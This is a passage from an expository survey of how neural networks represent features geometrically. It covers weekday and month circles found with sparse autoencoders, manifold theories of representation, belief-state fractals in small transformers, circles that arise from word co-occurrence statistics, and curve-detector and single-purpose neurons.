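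For the idealized weekday circle, the two coordinates are clearly dependent. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the day is Monday and the vertical coordinate has to be 0. Rotating the circle does not remove this dependence. With seven equally common days, the mutual information between the coordinates is at least 1.95 bits at every rotation, out of the 2.81 bits needed to specify a day completely. The best thin band passes through two days, such as Tuesday and Sunday, and so contains 29% of the points, compared with about 22% for a continuous circle. By both measures, the weekdays are much closer to an irreducible circle than to the dog breeds.

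Under the exact definition, however, the seven days are a mixture, because a line through Tuesday and Sunday contains two of the points and misses the other five. The same argument applies to any finite set of points. The index avoids this result by treating reducibility as a matter of degree, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be subjective.

The definition can also join features that ought to be separate, because it allows only rotations and shifts, which preserve angles. If two independent features have directions 60 degrees apart and their values are not normally distributed, no rotation will make their coordinates independent, so they would count as one irreducible feature. This matters because training does not determine the angles in a model's last layer, as Park and colleagues showed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) avoids this problem by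 treating a k-dimensional feature as a k-dimensional subspace, which remains a k-dimensional subspace under any invertible linear map. However, this alone does not determine whether the dimensions belong together.

### Superposition with wider features

Engels and colleagues used irreducible features to revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation vector is the sum

h = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + V_3 f_3 + …

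Each f_i is a short list of coordinates, and V_i is a matrix that places them in activation space. Most of the f_i are zero on any one input. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces has magnitude at most δ, a small number. If every feature has one coordinate, this is the original hypothesis.

Features that span more dimensions take up more room. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of features that fit in a space can still grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, d. But the exponent in their guarantee is proportional to d/k², where k is the largest number of dimensions that any feature has, so going from one-dimensional to two-dimensional features divides the exponent by four. If this guarantee is close to the true limit, there is strong pressure for models to fit each feature into as few dimensions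 as possible. It may not be close, since the upper limit they proved is much higher.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) state the hypothesis with a noise term and a limit on how many features can be active at once. They assume that fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) features are active, where μ is the largest dot product between unit vectors from different subspaces, so that the active features can be identified. When μ = 0.05, at most ten features can be active. They define a feature's dimension as the dimension of its subspace, which can be larger than that of its manifold, as with the character-count curve.

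### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. They expected the sparsity penalty to make an SAE cover a circle with many directions. Suppose the SAE had only two directions of length 1, one horizontal and one vertical. To rebuild a point at 45 degrees on the unit circle, it would need both at strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A third direction pointing at the point would need a strength of only 1. A large dictionary should therefore contain a cluster of similar directions for each circle.

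They first checked this on artificial data. An SAE with ten latents, trained on points from a single circle, spread its directions around the circle. When the data contained two circles in perpendicular planes, grouping the directions by angle recovered both circles almost exactly. They then applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2 small and to Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, in four steps:

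1. They clustered dictionary directions that point in similar directions. For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral, they took 65,536 directions from layer 8, linked each to its two nearest neighbours, and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This left about 2,700 clusters.
2. They ran the SAE on a large set of activation vectors and rebuilt each vector from one cluster at a time, setting all the other latents to zero. They skipped vectors that activated nothing in the cluster.
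3. They plotted the principal components of the rebuilt vectors and looked for shapes, examining about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by eye.
4. They computed the two indices for each GPT-2 cluster, averaging over several planes: the first and second principal components, the second and third, and so on up to the fifth. They ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M).

In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century, all in the right order. In Mistral they found circles for days and months. The Mistral circles also included related words, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

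The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component mostly tracked how strongly the feature was active, which changed the radius of the circle. Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole structure is best thought of as a cone, which is the shape expected if a feature's intensity scales its vector.

Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these circles by eye, so the ranking is a partly independent check that the circles are unusually hard to reduce. But the ranking depends on how one combines the indices. When the researchers scored each cluster by its better position on the two separate lists, the days came 8th and the years 12th, while the months fell to 105th. They were also unsure whether the other high-scoring clusters contained features they had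 failed to interpret. In Mistral, they found no other obviously interesting features that were clearly irreducible.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the order is the important part of the result. Weekday vectors could easily be similar to one another just because the words are similar. But seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, and only one is the order of the week. Twelve months can be arranged in about 20 million ways. A theory that only lists the features and requires their directions to be nearly perpendicular gives no reason to expect the calendar order.

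Dalili and Mahdavi built the multidimensional hypothesis into an autoencoder by giving each unit a small subspace instead of a single direction. Only a limited number of units can be active at once. They compared it with a standard SAE on the names of months, at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Among the standard SAE's latents that responded to months, the 12 most important contributed 28% of the activation. In the new version, two units contributed 67% of a comparable total, and the more important one contained all twelve months in a ring. On GPT-2, the new version reconstructed activations less accurately than the standard SAE. The ring is also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because an autoencoder whose units are subspaces will return subspaces whatever the model does, just as an ordinary SAE returns directions.

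### Rewriting a circle as separate directions

One objection is that any multidimensional feature can be rewritten as several one-dimensional ones. If a feature has coordinates f_1 and f_2 along the directions v_1 and v_2, it adds f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 to the activation vector, which is the sum of two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their hypothesis a stricter version of the one-dimensional hypothesis.

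They reply that the extra strictness matters. Listing the horizontal and vertical coordinates as two separate features leaves out how each constrains the other. At full strength, the squares of the two coordinates always add up to 1. If the coordinates were separate features, one would expect to see other combinations too.

The coordinates also fail Olah's scaling condition when taken separately. Doubling Tuesday's horizontal coordinate moves the point from (0.62, 0.78) to (1.25, 0.78), which changes its angle from 51 degrees to 32. This shifts the angle more than a third of the way to Monday's, so the new point does not represent a stronger Tuesday.

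A harder objection to answer is that the circle can be described as seven features, one for each day. Each of these is a ray with a fixed meaning, so it passes the scaling test. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) favours an explanation of this kind for months. In its experiments, the arrangement of month-related features matched how often they were active together, which suggests separate features in superposition. It contrasts this with patterns that emerged with uncorrelated inputs, where the model seemed to encode a value directly. The two indices cannot distinguish seven features from one, because they depend only on the positions of the points, which are the same in both cases.

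Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature. The circles that Engels and colleagues found mostly consisted of separate clumps with nothing between neighbouring days. In a further test with Mistral, however, phrases such as "very early on Monday" did fall between days.

Separate features for each day can even account for a point between two days. Adding half of Tuesday's vector to half of Wednesday's gives a vector that points exactly halfway between them, with a length of 0.90 instead of 1. If scaling a vector changes only the intensity of what it represents, this vector has the same meaning as the point on the circle, only slightly weaker. Olah concedes that any multidimensional feature can probably be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones, and argues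 only that a continuous representation is more naturally described as a single feature. Better evidence would have to come from how the model uses the circle, and Engels and colleagues did change the model's answers to calendar questions by moving activations around it.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "linear" means. Lee and colleagues count the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, although a circle can meet both of Olah's conditions. Engels and colleagues accept both uses of the word.

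A feature whose meaning changed with the length of its vector would contradict Olah's version. Lee and colleagues cite a possible example from Csordás and colleagues (2024), who studied gated recurrent units, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. These networks used concentric layers to encode a token's position, so vectors with the same direction but different lengths could represent different positions.

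## The view that the curved shape is the basic unit

Some researchers take a feature's shape as the basic unit, and treat directions as a way of measuring it, because different shapes can occupy the same subspace. A circle, a spiral and a figure of eight can all lie in one plane, so if we know only that a feature occupies a two-dimensional subspace, we don't know which of its values are neighbours or how far apart they are.

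The broadest case for this view comes from *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay describes geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks. Nobody could fully explain how a laptop sorts a list of numbers without knowing what bits are. By the same reasoning, an account of how a network calculates has to include the shapes it calculates on.

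The essay mainly criticizes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for breaking these shapes into pieces. One example is a set of activation vectors for words that rhyme more or less well with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE needed 23 latents to reconstruct it. Their automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", the token "Horde" and legal terms such as "Petitioner", and none mentions rhyme. The labelling method may be partly to blame, but Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* also reports that each SAE direction typically covers only a region of a shape. Goodfire has since built dictionaries whose units are blocks of directions.

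Goodfire's other example is a small model that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives around a valley. Although the car's position is a single number, which a direction could represent, the vectors for different positions formed a curved string. The researchers fitted a curve to this string. When they moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills, but when they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight paths in language models as well.

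In a footnote, the essay defines "linear" as the claim that concepts are directions and their intensity is the distance along them. Its argument is therefore aimed at one-dimensional features and is compatible with curved features that add together.

### Features as spaces of values

Saying that a shape matches a concept requires a definition of the concept that does not depend on the network. Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley proposed one in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values Z with a distance d(z, z′) between any two of them. For dates, Z is a circle 365 days around, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. A feature that can only be present or absent has a single value.

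In their theory, an activation is a sum of terms ρv, where each v is a vector of length 1. The theory makes two assumptions about how v depends on the feature's value z.

The first is that v = φ(z), where φ is continuous and maps different values to different vectors. If Z is closed and bounded, the vectors must form a shape with the same topology as Z. The network can stretch and bend the shape but can't tear it or glue parts of it together, so the vectors for the dates must form a closed loop.

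The second assumption is that, for values close to each other, cosine similarity depends only on distance:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

Here g can be any sufficiently smooth function that decreases at zero. From these assumptions they proved that the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path in Z:

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in Z

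The proof starts from the squared distance between two vectors of length 1, which is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For two nearby values this gives

|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

because g(0) = 1. Taking the square root shows that each short step on the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step in Z. One then divides a long path into short steps and adds them up. The error in each step shrinks with d², so doubling the number of steps at least halves the total error, and in the limit it disappears.

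On the idealized weekday circle, two moments d days apart have a cosine similarity of cos(2πd/7), so the constant, which is the path length per day, is 2π/7, or about 0.90. The path from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 long, while the straight line between them is 1.95. Raising the circle one unit above the origin makes the cosine similarity of distant days much higher. But once the vectors are rescaled to length 1, every path length is divided by √2, so the proportions stay the same. Path lengths are therefore a better guide to a feature's structure than the cosine similarity of distant values.

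The second assumption already contains much of this conclusion, because it ties short distances on the manifold to short distances in Z. The theorem extends this relationship to long paths. Whether real models satisfy the assumption is an empirical question.

### Why a network would bend a curve

Even when a feature's values form a simple line, such as the years of a century, a network may bend that line through many dimensions. The three mathematicians explain this by what the next layer can read. If z is the only coordinate of φ(z) that varies, every linear probe rises or falls steadily along the line, so none can pick out the middle. If z² is also a coordinate, a probe can return z − z², which is highest halfway between 0 and 1, and a later layer could use that to detect the 1950s.

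In their construction, reading every polynomial up to degree p takes up to p + 2 dimensions, including one that keeps the vectors at length 1. Bending a curve further can therefore help a network when later layers need finer distinctions. This would explain why the character-count curve of Gurnee and colleagues needed six principal components even though a count is a single number.

### Tests on years, dates and colours

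For colours and dates, the theory's first tests used text embeddings (vectors that summarize a text) from an OpenAI model. For the years of the 20th century, they used activations that Engels and colleagues had extracted from GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder. The colours formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, the dates formed another rough loop, and the years formed a winding curve.

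To measure distance along the curve of years, the researchers linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through these links. The years came out in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, as the first assumption predicts, but the distances did not match the calendar because recent years were too far apart. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and distances had a correlation of 0.99 with those measured along the curve. For dates, ordinary calendar distance around a circle gave a correlation of 0.97, while the results for colours supported the theory only weakly.

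The 0.99 is weak evidence because the researchers chose the logarithm after the calendar scale had failed. Predicting the scale for another model in advance would be a stronger test. The results for dates and colours also depend on keeping only the first few principal components, and the researchers say that the discarded ones often had clear structure. They suspect that distance around a circle captures only part of how the model represents similarity between dates or colours.

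A later method starts from the functions that a probe can read. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that an activation vector is φ(z) plus a term that is independent of z. The method searches for a function f of the year and a linear probe w·x + b at the same time, so that the probe predicts f(z) as well as possible. It then finds further functions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and estimates the direction u that goes with each. The curve is

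φ(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + u_3 f_3(z) + …

Modell applied this to the names of 29,503 songs, films and books in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, keeping half for testing. In the middle of the network, the function that was easiest to read was close to the release year. The first five functions together could approximately separate the decades, although probes predicted these functions with an R² of only 0.34 to 0.44 on the test half. Adding a point on the curve to the activation at the end of a title made the model more likely to complete the release date with the matching year. This worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. It also worked much better for some years than for others.

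### Belief states in small transformers

In those tests the researchers had to guess what space the network represents. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by generating the training data with hidden Markov models, which are processes that output a token each time they move from one hidden state to another.

One of their examples outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and keeps repeating this cycle. Its hidden state is its place in the cycle. Suppose an observer with no idea of the place sees a 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely to have produced it as the random bit, so the next token is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, so a 0 comes next. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities it assigns to the hidden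 states. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the process's next token. They then used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional final activations onto the triangle, and the fractal appeared. To check whether the regression had created the pattern, they fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%, and the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre.

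A second process had 36 belief states, some of which gave the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the belief states well (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented differences that matter only for predicting later tokens. The close match with the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

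These are some of the best results for the view that a network's geometry follows from its task, because theory predicted a complicated shape. But the networks were tiny, and the researchers did not test whether the networks used the shape. A fractal is also not a manifold, since it never looks flat up close. The result also fits the multidimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis, because the map to the triangle is linear. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), transformers trained on Mess3 have a different fractal between attention and the MLP, and only the final output matches the belief states.

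### Mean and spread in Llama

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in an ordinary language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its prediction gives a probability for every possible next number. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the distribution that produced the list.

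The researchers averaged the model's activations for means from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each set of averages formed a smooth, strongly curved line, and other models showed similar curves.

They then trained linear probes to recognize nine values of the mean, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes were 87% accurate in the first layer and 99% in the last. Their directions turned gradually as the mean increased, and a probe that could tell 300 from 350 got steadily worse on pairs of means further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues take this as evidence that no single direction represents the mean.

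The turning of the probes is weak evidence of a curve, though, because they would also turn if the means lay on a straight line. Suppose each mean t is at the point (1, t). The correct mean gets the highest score if the probe for each t_i uses the weights (−t_i²/2, t_i), which point in a different direction for each t_i. Sarfati and colleagues stress that the probes and the activations have different geometries.

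Interventions give better evidence. The researchers took activations for a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide. When they moved the activations along a smooth curve through the averages instead, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100. A similar method based on the probes worked only between 300 and 500.

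This widening does not follow from the way a language model computes its output. A normal distribution gives the number n a probability proportional to

exp(μn/σ² − n²/(2σ²))

Under the softmax rule, a model could produce a normal distribution over numbers n from a final vector with two coordinates, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), if the word vectors let it read off n and n². All normal distributions would then lie in a flat plane, and a straight path from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 would keep the standard deviation at 100. Llama did not behave this way, so the curve is a finding about how Llama represents these distributions.

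However, leaving the curve of constant standard deviation is not always unnatural, since Llama can do so on its own. When the researchers switched the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted distribution first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

### Where the curves fail to add

So far, the manifold view mostly adds detail to the claim that multidimensional features add. Modell's formulas still describe an activation as a sum, but specify the shape and distances within each term. One of the findings in *The Shape of Beliefs* could be a more serious challenge. If the mean and the standard deviation were two features that add, one could predict the activation for any combination from the two curves:

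c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + [c(μ, 100) − c(500, 100)] + [c(500, σ) − c(500, 100)]

The predictions did not match the real averages. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the two quantities interact non-linearly, which would make the two-dimensional surface the natural unit.

But the prediction would also fail in the flat plane described above, where the first coordinate is μ/σ². For a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 200, the formula gives 500/40,000 + 100/10,000 = 0.0225, which corresponds to a mean of 900 instead of 600. The quantities that add in that plane are μ/σ² and 1/σ². The failure in Llama therefore shows that the mean and the standard deviation do not add, but some other pair of quantities might. Similarly, the Othello experiments succeeded with "mine" and "yours" after failing with "black" and "white".

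### Features that are whole functions

A belief about the mean can be more complicated than a single value, since a model may assign high probability to two means and low probability to everything between them. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, propose that networks represent a belief like this as a feature field, which assigns a number to every point of a space. Their examples also include value functions, which measure how good each situation is for an agent.

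Where an ordinary probe has one vector, a linear field probe has a vector Ψ(z) for each point z. A single activation vector x then gives a whole function of z:

f(z) = x·Ψ(z)

The nine probes for Llama's mean are a coarse version of this, with Ψ known at nine points. Yocum and colleagues proved that the shape formed by the vectors Ψ(z) determines which functions the network can represent linearly, because x·Ψ(z) is always a weighted sum of the coordinates of Ψ(z).

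If Ψ follows a flat circle for the days of the week, the only available functions are a cos θ + b sin θ, which have a single peak. A single peak is enough when the model only has to represent one day at a time, but uncertainty between Monday and Thursday needs two. Averaging the two days' vectors would produce one low peak between Tuesday and Wednesday. To represent both possibilities, the circle has to bend into further dimensions, for example with cos 2θ and sin 2θ as extra coordinates.

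### A smooth curve through any few points

One objection to the manifold view is that one can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, whatever they represent. The theory of Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley does not rule this out. If a feature has only seven separate values, every way of giving them different vectors counts as continuous, so the first assumption does not constrain their arrangement. The choice of distance adds more freedom, as with the logarithmic scale for years.

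This objection does not apply to the fractal in Mess3, because Shai and colleagues could calculate it without looking at the network. It applies less to the weekdays and months, because few of the possible arrangements put them in calendar order. For other features, the best way to meet the objection is to use many values and test on new data, as Modell did with release dates. A probe predicted the decades of thousands of works it had not seen, which Modell's method could not have guaranteed. The smoothness of the curve is weak evidence, because the method favours smooth curves by design.

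As with the weekday circle, even dense data can't rule out describing the shape with separate directions. In this case there would be one direction for each decade, fading gradually into the next. The choice between the two descriptions would then depend on which better explains where the shape comes from and how the network uses it.

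## The view that the shapes come from data statistics and discrete units do the work

Even if months form a circle inside a language model, the model may not use circles to compute. There are two independent arguments for this view. One is that the circle is a by-product of how often words appear together in the training text. The other is that the model computes with discrete units, such as single neurons, and a curve is only the pattern that appears when someone plots their activity together. Some of the researchers who supplied the evidence for these arguments reject that view.

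### A circle from word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle of months from how often month names appear together in text. "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August", and in general the chance of finding two months together depends only on the gap between them. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount doesn't change that chance.

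Their theory covers word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words i and j, the quantity that matters is approximately

M_ij = log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)]

Here P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together, and P_i P_j is what it would be if they were unrelated. Earlier work by Karkada showed that these models learn the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is scaled to length 1, and a word's coordinate along it is the word's entry times the square root of the eigenvalue.

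Four seasons are enough to show where the circle comes from. Suppose M has the following entries, of which only the relative sizes matter:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, so this is a circulant matrix. Multiplying it by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 5 − 1 = 4 for winter, 2 − 2 = 0 for spring, and (4, 0, −4, 0) overall, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. These two patterns are the cosine and sine of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. With the scaling above, winter is at (1.41, 0), spring at (0, 1.41), summer at (−1.41, 0) and autumn at (0, −1.41), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

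One of the two remaining patterns is (1, 1, 1, 1), which disappears when researchers subtract the average vector. The other is (1, −1, 1, −1), which has eigenvalue 2 and puts winter and summer 0.71 above the plane of the circle and spring and autumn 0.71 below it.

The same thing happens with any number n of evenly spaced words. If c_d is the entry for two words d places apart, then

Σ c_d cos(2πk(j + d)/n) = λ_k cos(2πkj/n), with λ_k = Σ c_d cos(2πkd/n)

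because the sine terms for d and −d cancel. Waves are therefore always eigenvectors, but the word counts determine which wave is largest. If neighbouring seasons had the entry 1 and opposite seasons 2, the up-and-down pattern would have eigenvalue 5 and the circle only 3. The circle comes first in real text because words that are close in time occur together more often.

Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance for both months and years, which let them calculate the size of every wave. For a cycle of many evenly spaced words, the wave that repeats n times a year has amplitude

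a_n = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls, in units of half a year. If σ is 1, the twice-a-year wave is about half as large as the main one, and the next is about a third as large. Years do not wrap around, so the theory gives them an open curve, again with smaller and faster waves on top.

This offers a second explanation for why a network would bend a simple line of values through many dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley had explained such bends by what later layers need to read, but word2vec has no such layers, and its vectors for years still bend as the word counts predict. Karkada and colleagues also proved that a linear probe can recover a word's position on the calendar or timeline by adding up waves, with an error that shrinks as it includes more of the faster ones. A linear probe's success at recovering dates is therefore not evidence that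 training gave the model a special date feature.

The predicted curves matched vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations from large language models well. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states predicted the main patterns reasonably well. The proofs are about word embeddings, so the evidence for large language models is still only that their activations resemble the predicted curves.

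### Deleting the months' shared sentences

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, removing those appearances should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues took the matrix M for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, deleted every entry for a pair of months, and computed vectors of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a common verb.)

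Other seasonal words explain this. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August", so two winter months have similar vectors even if they never appear in the same sentence. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary, while the deletion affects only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

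The experiment shows how firmly text determines the circle, but it also partly supports the manifold view. To explain the result, Karkada and colleagues assumed that each seasonal word has a position in the year and becomes more likely near it. If so, a continuous variable, the time of year, shapes the word counts, and a network that reproduces the counts has in effect recovered that variable.

Word counts also don't explain everything in a large model. When a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the model's vectors for the months became more circular from layer to layer. A theory in which each word has one fixed vector cannot account for this change.

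### Correlated words in a small space

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* traces a similar circle in a network that has to store words in superposition. Each input is a list of 10,000 entries, with a 1 for every word that occurs in a chunk of Wikipedia text and a 0 for every other word. The network compresses the list into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild it. If w_i is the direction for word i, and f_i is 1 when that word is present, the rebuilt value is

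f̂_i = ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i), with the sum over all j other than i

The sum is interference from other words. Elhage and colleagues mostly treated interference as noise that the network has to filter out. But in real text, "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together. If their directions are similar, each raises the reading for the other, which is usually correct. The researchers call this constructive interference. When a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel, as expected for vectors spread around a circle. With m = 1,000, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order.

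Training can favour this arrangement because it needs smaller weights. If the network filters out interference with ReLU, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the directions for 10,000 words have a total squared length of about 10,000. If the network instead keeps only the 200 leading components of the data, the total is 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the smaller total.

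Whether the features form a circle depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations went around a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, it made them all perpendicular to each other, so they no longer formed a circle. In the text experiment, the months also became nearly perpendicular as m increased, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept their order up to larger values of m.

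This is some of the best evidence that a circle can be a by-product. The data contained the same cycle throughout, but the network stopped using a circle once it had enough space. However, its only task was to copy a list of words, which doesn't require working out which month comes two months after November.

### When a task needs the shape

The same paper describes networks trained on tasks for which a shape was useful. One network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to give their relative position, such as "north-west". Another did modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two cities or numbers occurred together more often than others. Co-occurrence statistics therefore could not produce a map or a circle.

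Both appeared anyway. In the city network, a linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then kept only the few dimensions that held the coordinates (or, for addition, the sines and cosines) and replaced the rest with their averages. In a second test, they removed those few dimensions instead.

| | City positions | Modular addition |
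|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 97.9% correct | 100% correct |
| Only the map or circle kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Map or circle removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

These networks relied on the shape. The paper therefore distinguishes "presence-coding" features, which detect whether something is there, from "value-coding" features, which represent a quantity.

In small networks, where the researcher controls the data, comparing a shape with the pattern of features that occur together can show whether the shape comes from data statistics or from the computation the network must do. The comparison is less useful for months in a language model. Months follow a cycle in text, and questions about dates require arithmetic on a cycle, so either cause would produce the same circle.

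Knowing where a shape comes from also doesn't show whether a model uses it. Karkada and colleagues' theory traces the geometry to text, but they believe that language models exploit it. They cite studies in which language models learned the statistics of word pairs before more complicated patterns, so a model could learn a circle from text before it learns to calculate with it.

### Ten curve detectors

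The best-studied example supporting discrete units comes from vision. *Curve Detectors* studied InceptionV1's ten curve neurons. For one of them, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how active the neuron was. The images that activated it strongly contained curves at its preferred orientation, and those with the most negative pre-ReLU values contained curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation. Simple drawings of curves could raise the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference.

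Each neuron therefore has a clear function, which researchers could identify without finding a curve in activation space. But the ten neurons leave gaps in their coverage. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Some latents matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curve orientations that those neurons missed. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three latents, two for single curves and one for both. As Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double-curve latent became weaker and the single-curve ones stronger, which suggests that the neuron combined two features.

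Gorton presents these as early examples, without a systematic test. They support the idea of separate detectors in superposition, with more detectors than neurons. But they would also make sense if orientation were continuous, since a larger dictionary could then always place a new detector between two old ones.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, defend the second reading in *Structuring Sparsity*. They replaced the single directions of an SAE with blocks of directions. Their method selects the few blocks with the largest total activation and lets the coordinates inside each block vary freely. In InceptionV1, they found that the curve neurons all read from one continuous manifold of curves. The manifold also had faster waves like those in the theory of Karkada and colleagues. As with the month ring of Dalili and Mahdavi, the method favours this outcome, so the result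 shows that the continuous description is possible but doesn't rule out the discrete one.

### Neurons with one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that most neurons in language models only seem to respond to several unrelated things. Until recently, that appearance would have kept most researchers from extending the argument from curve detectors to language models. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (each pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

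Earlier results were very different. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and many of the remaining mixtures to growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these inputs were unrelated.

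If this is right, superposition explains much less than most researchers had thought. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller vision models covered broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated concepts. Larger models divided these categories more finely, for example into particular kinds of car. However, Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing.

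In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoided part of this problem by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

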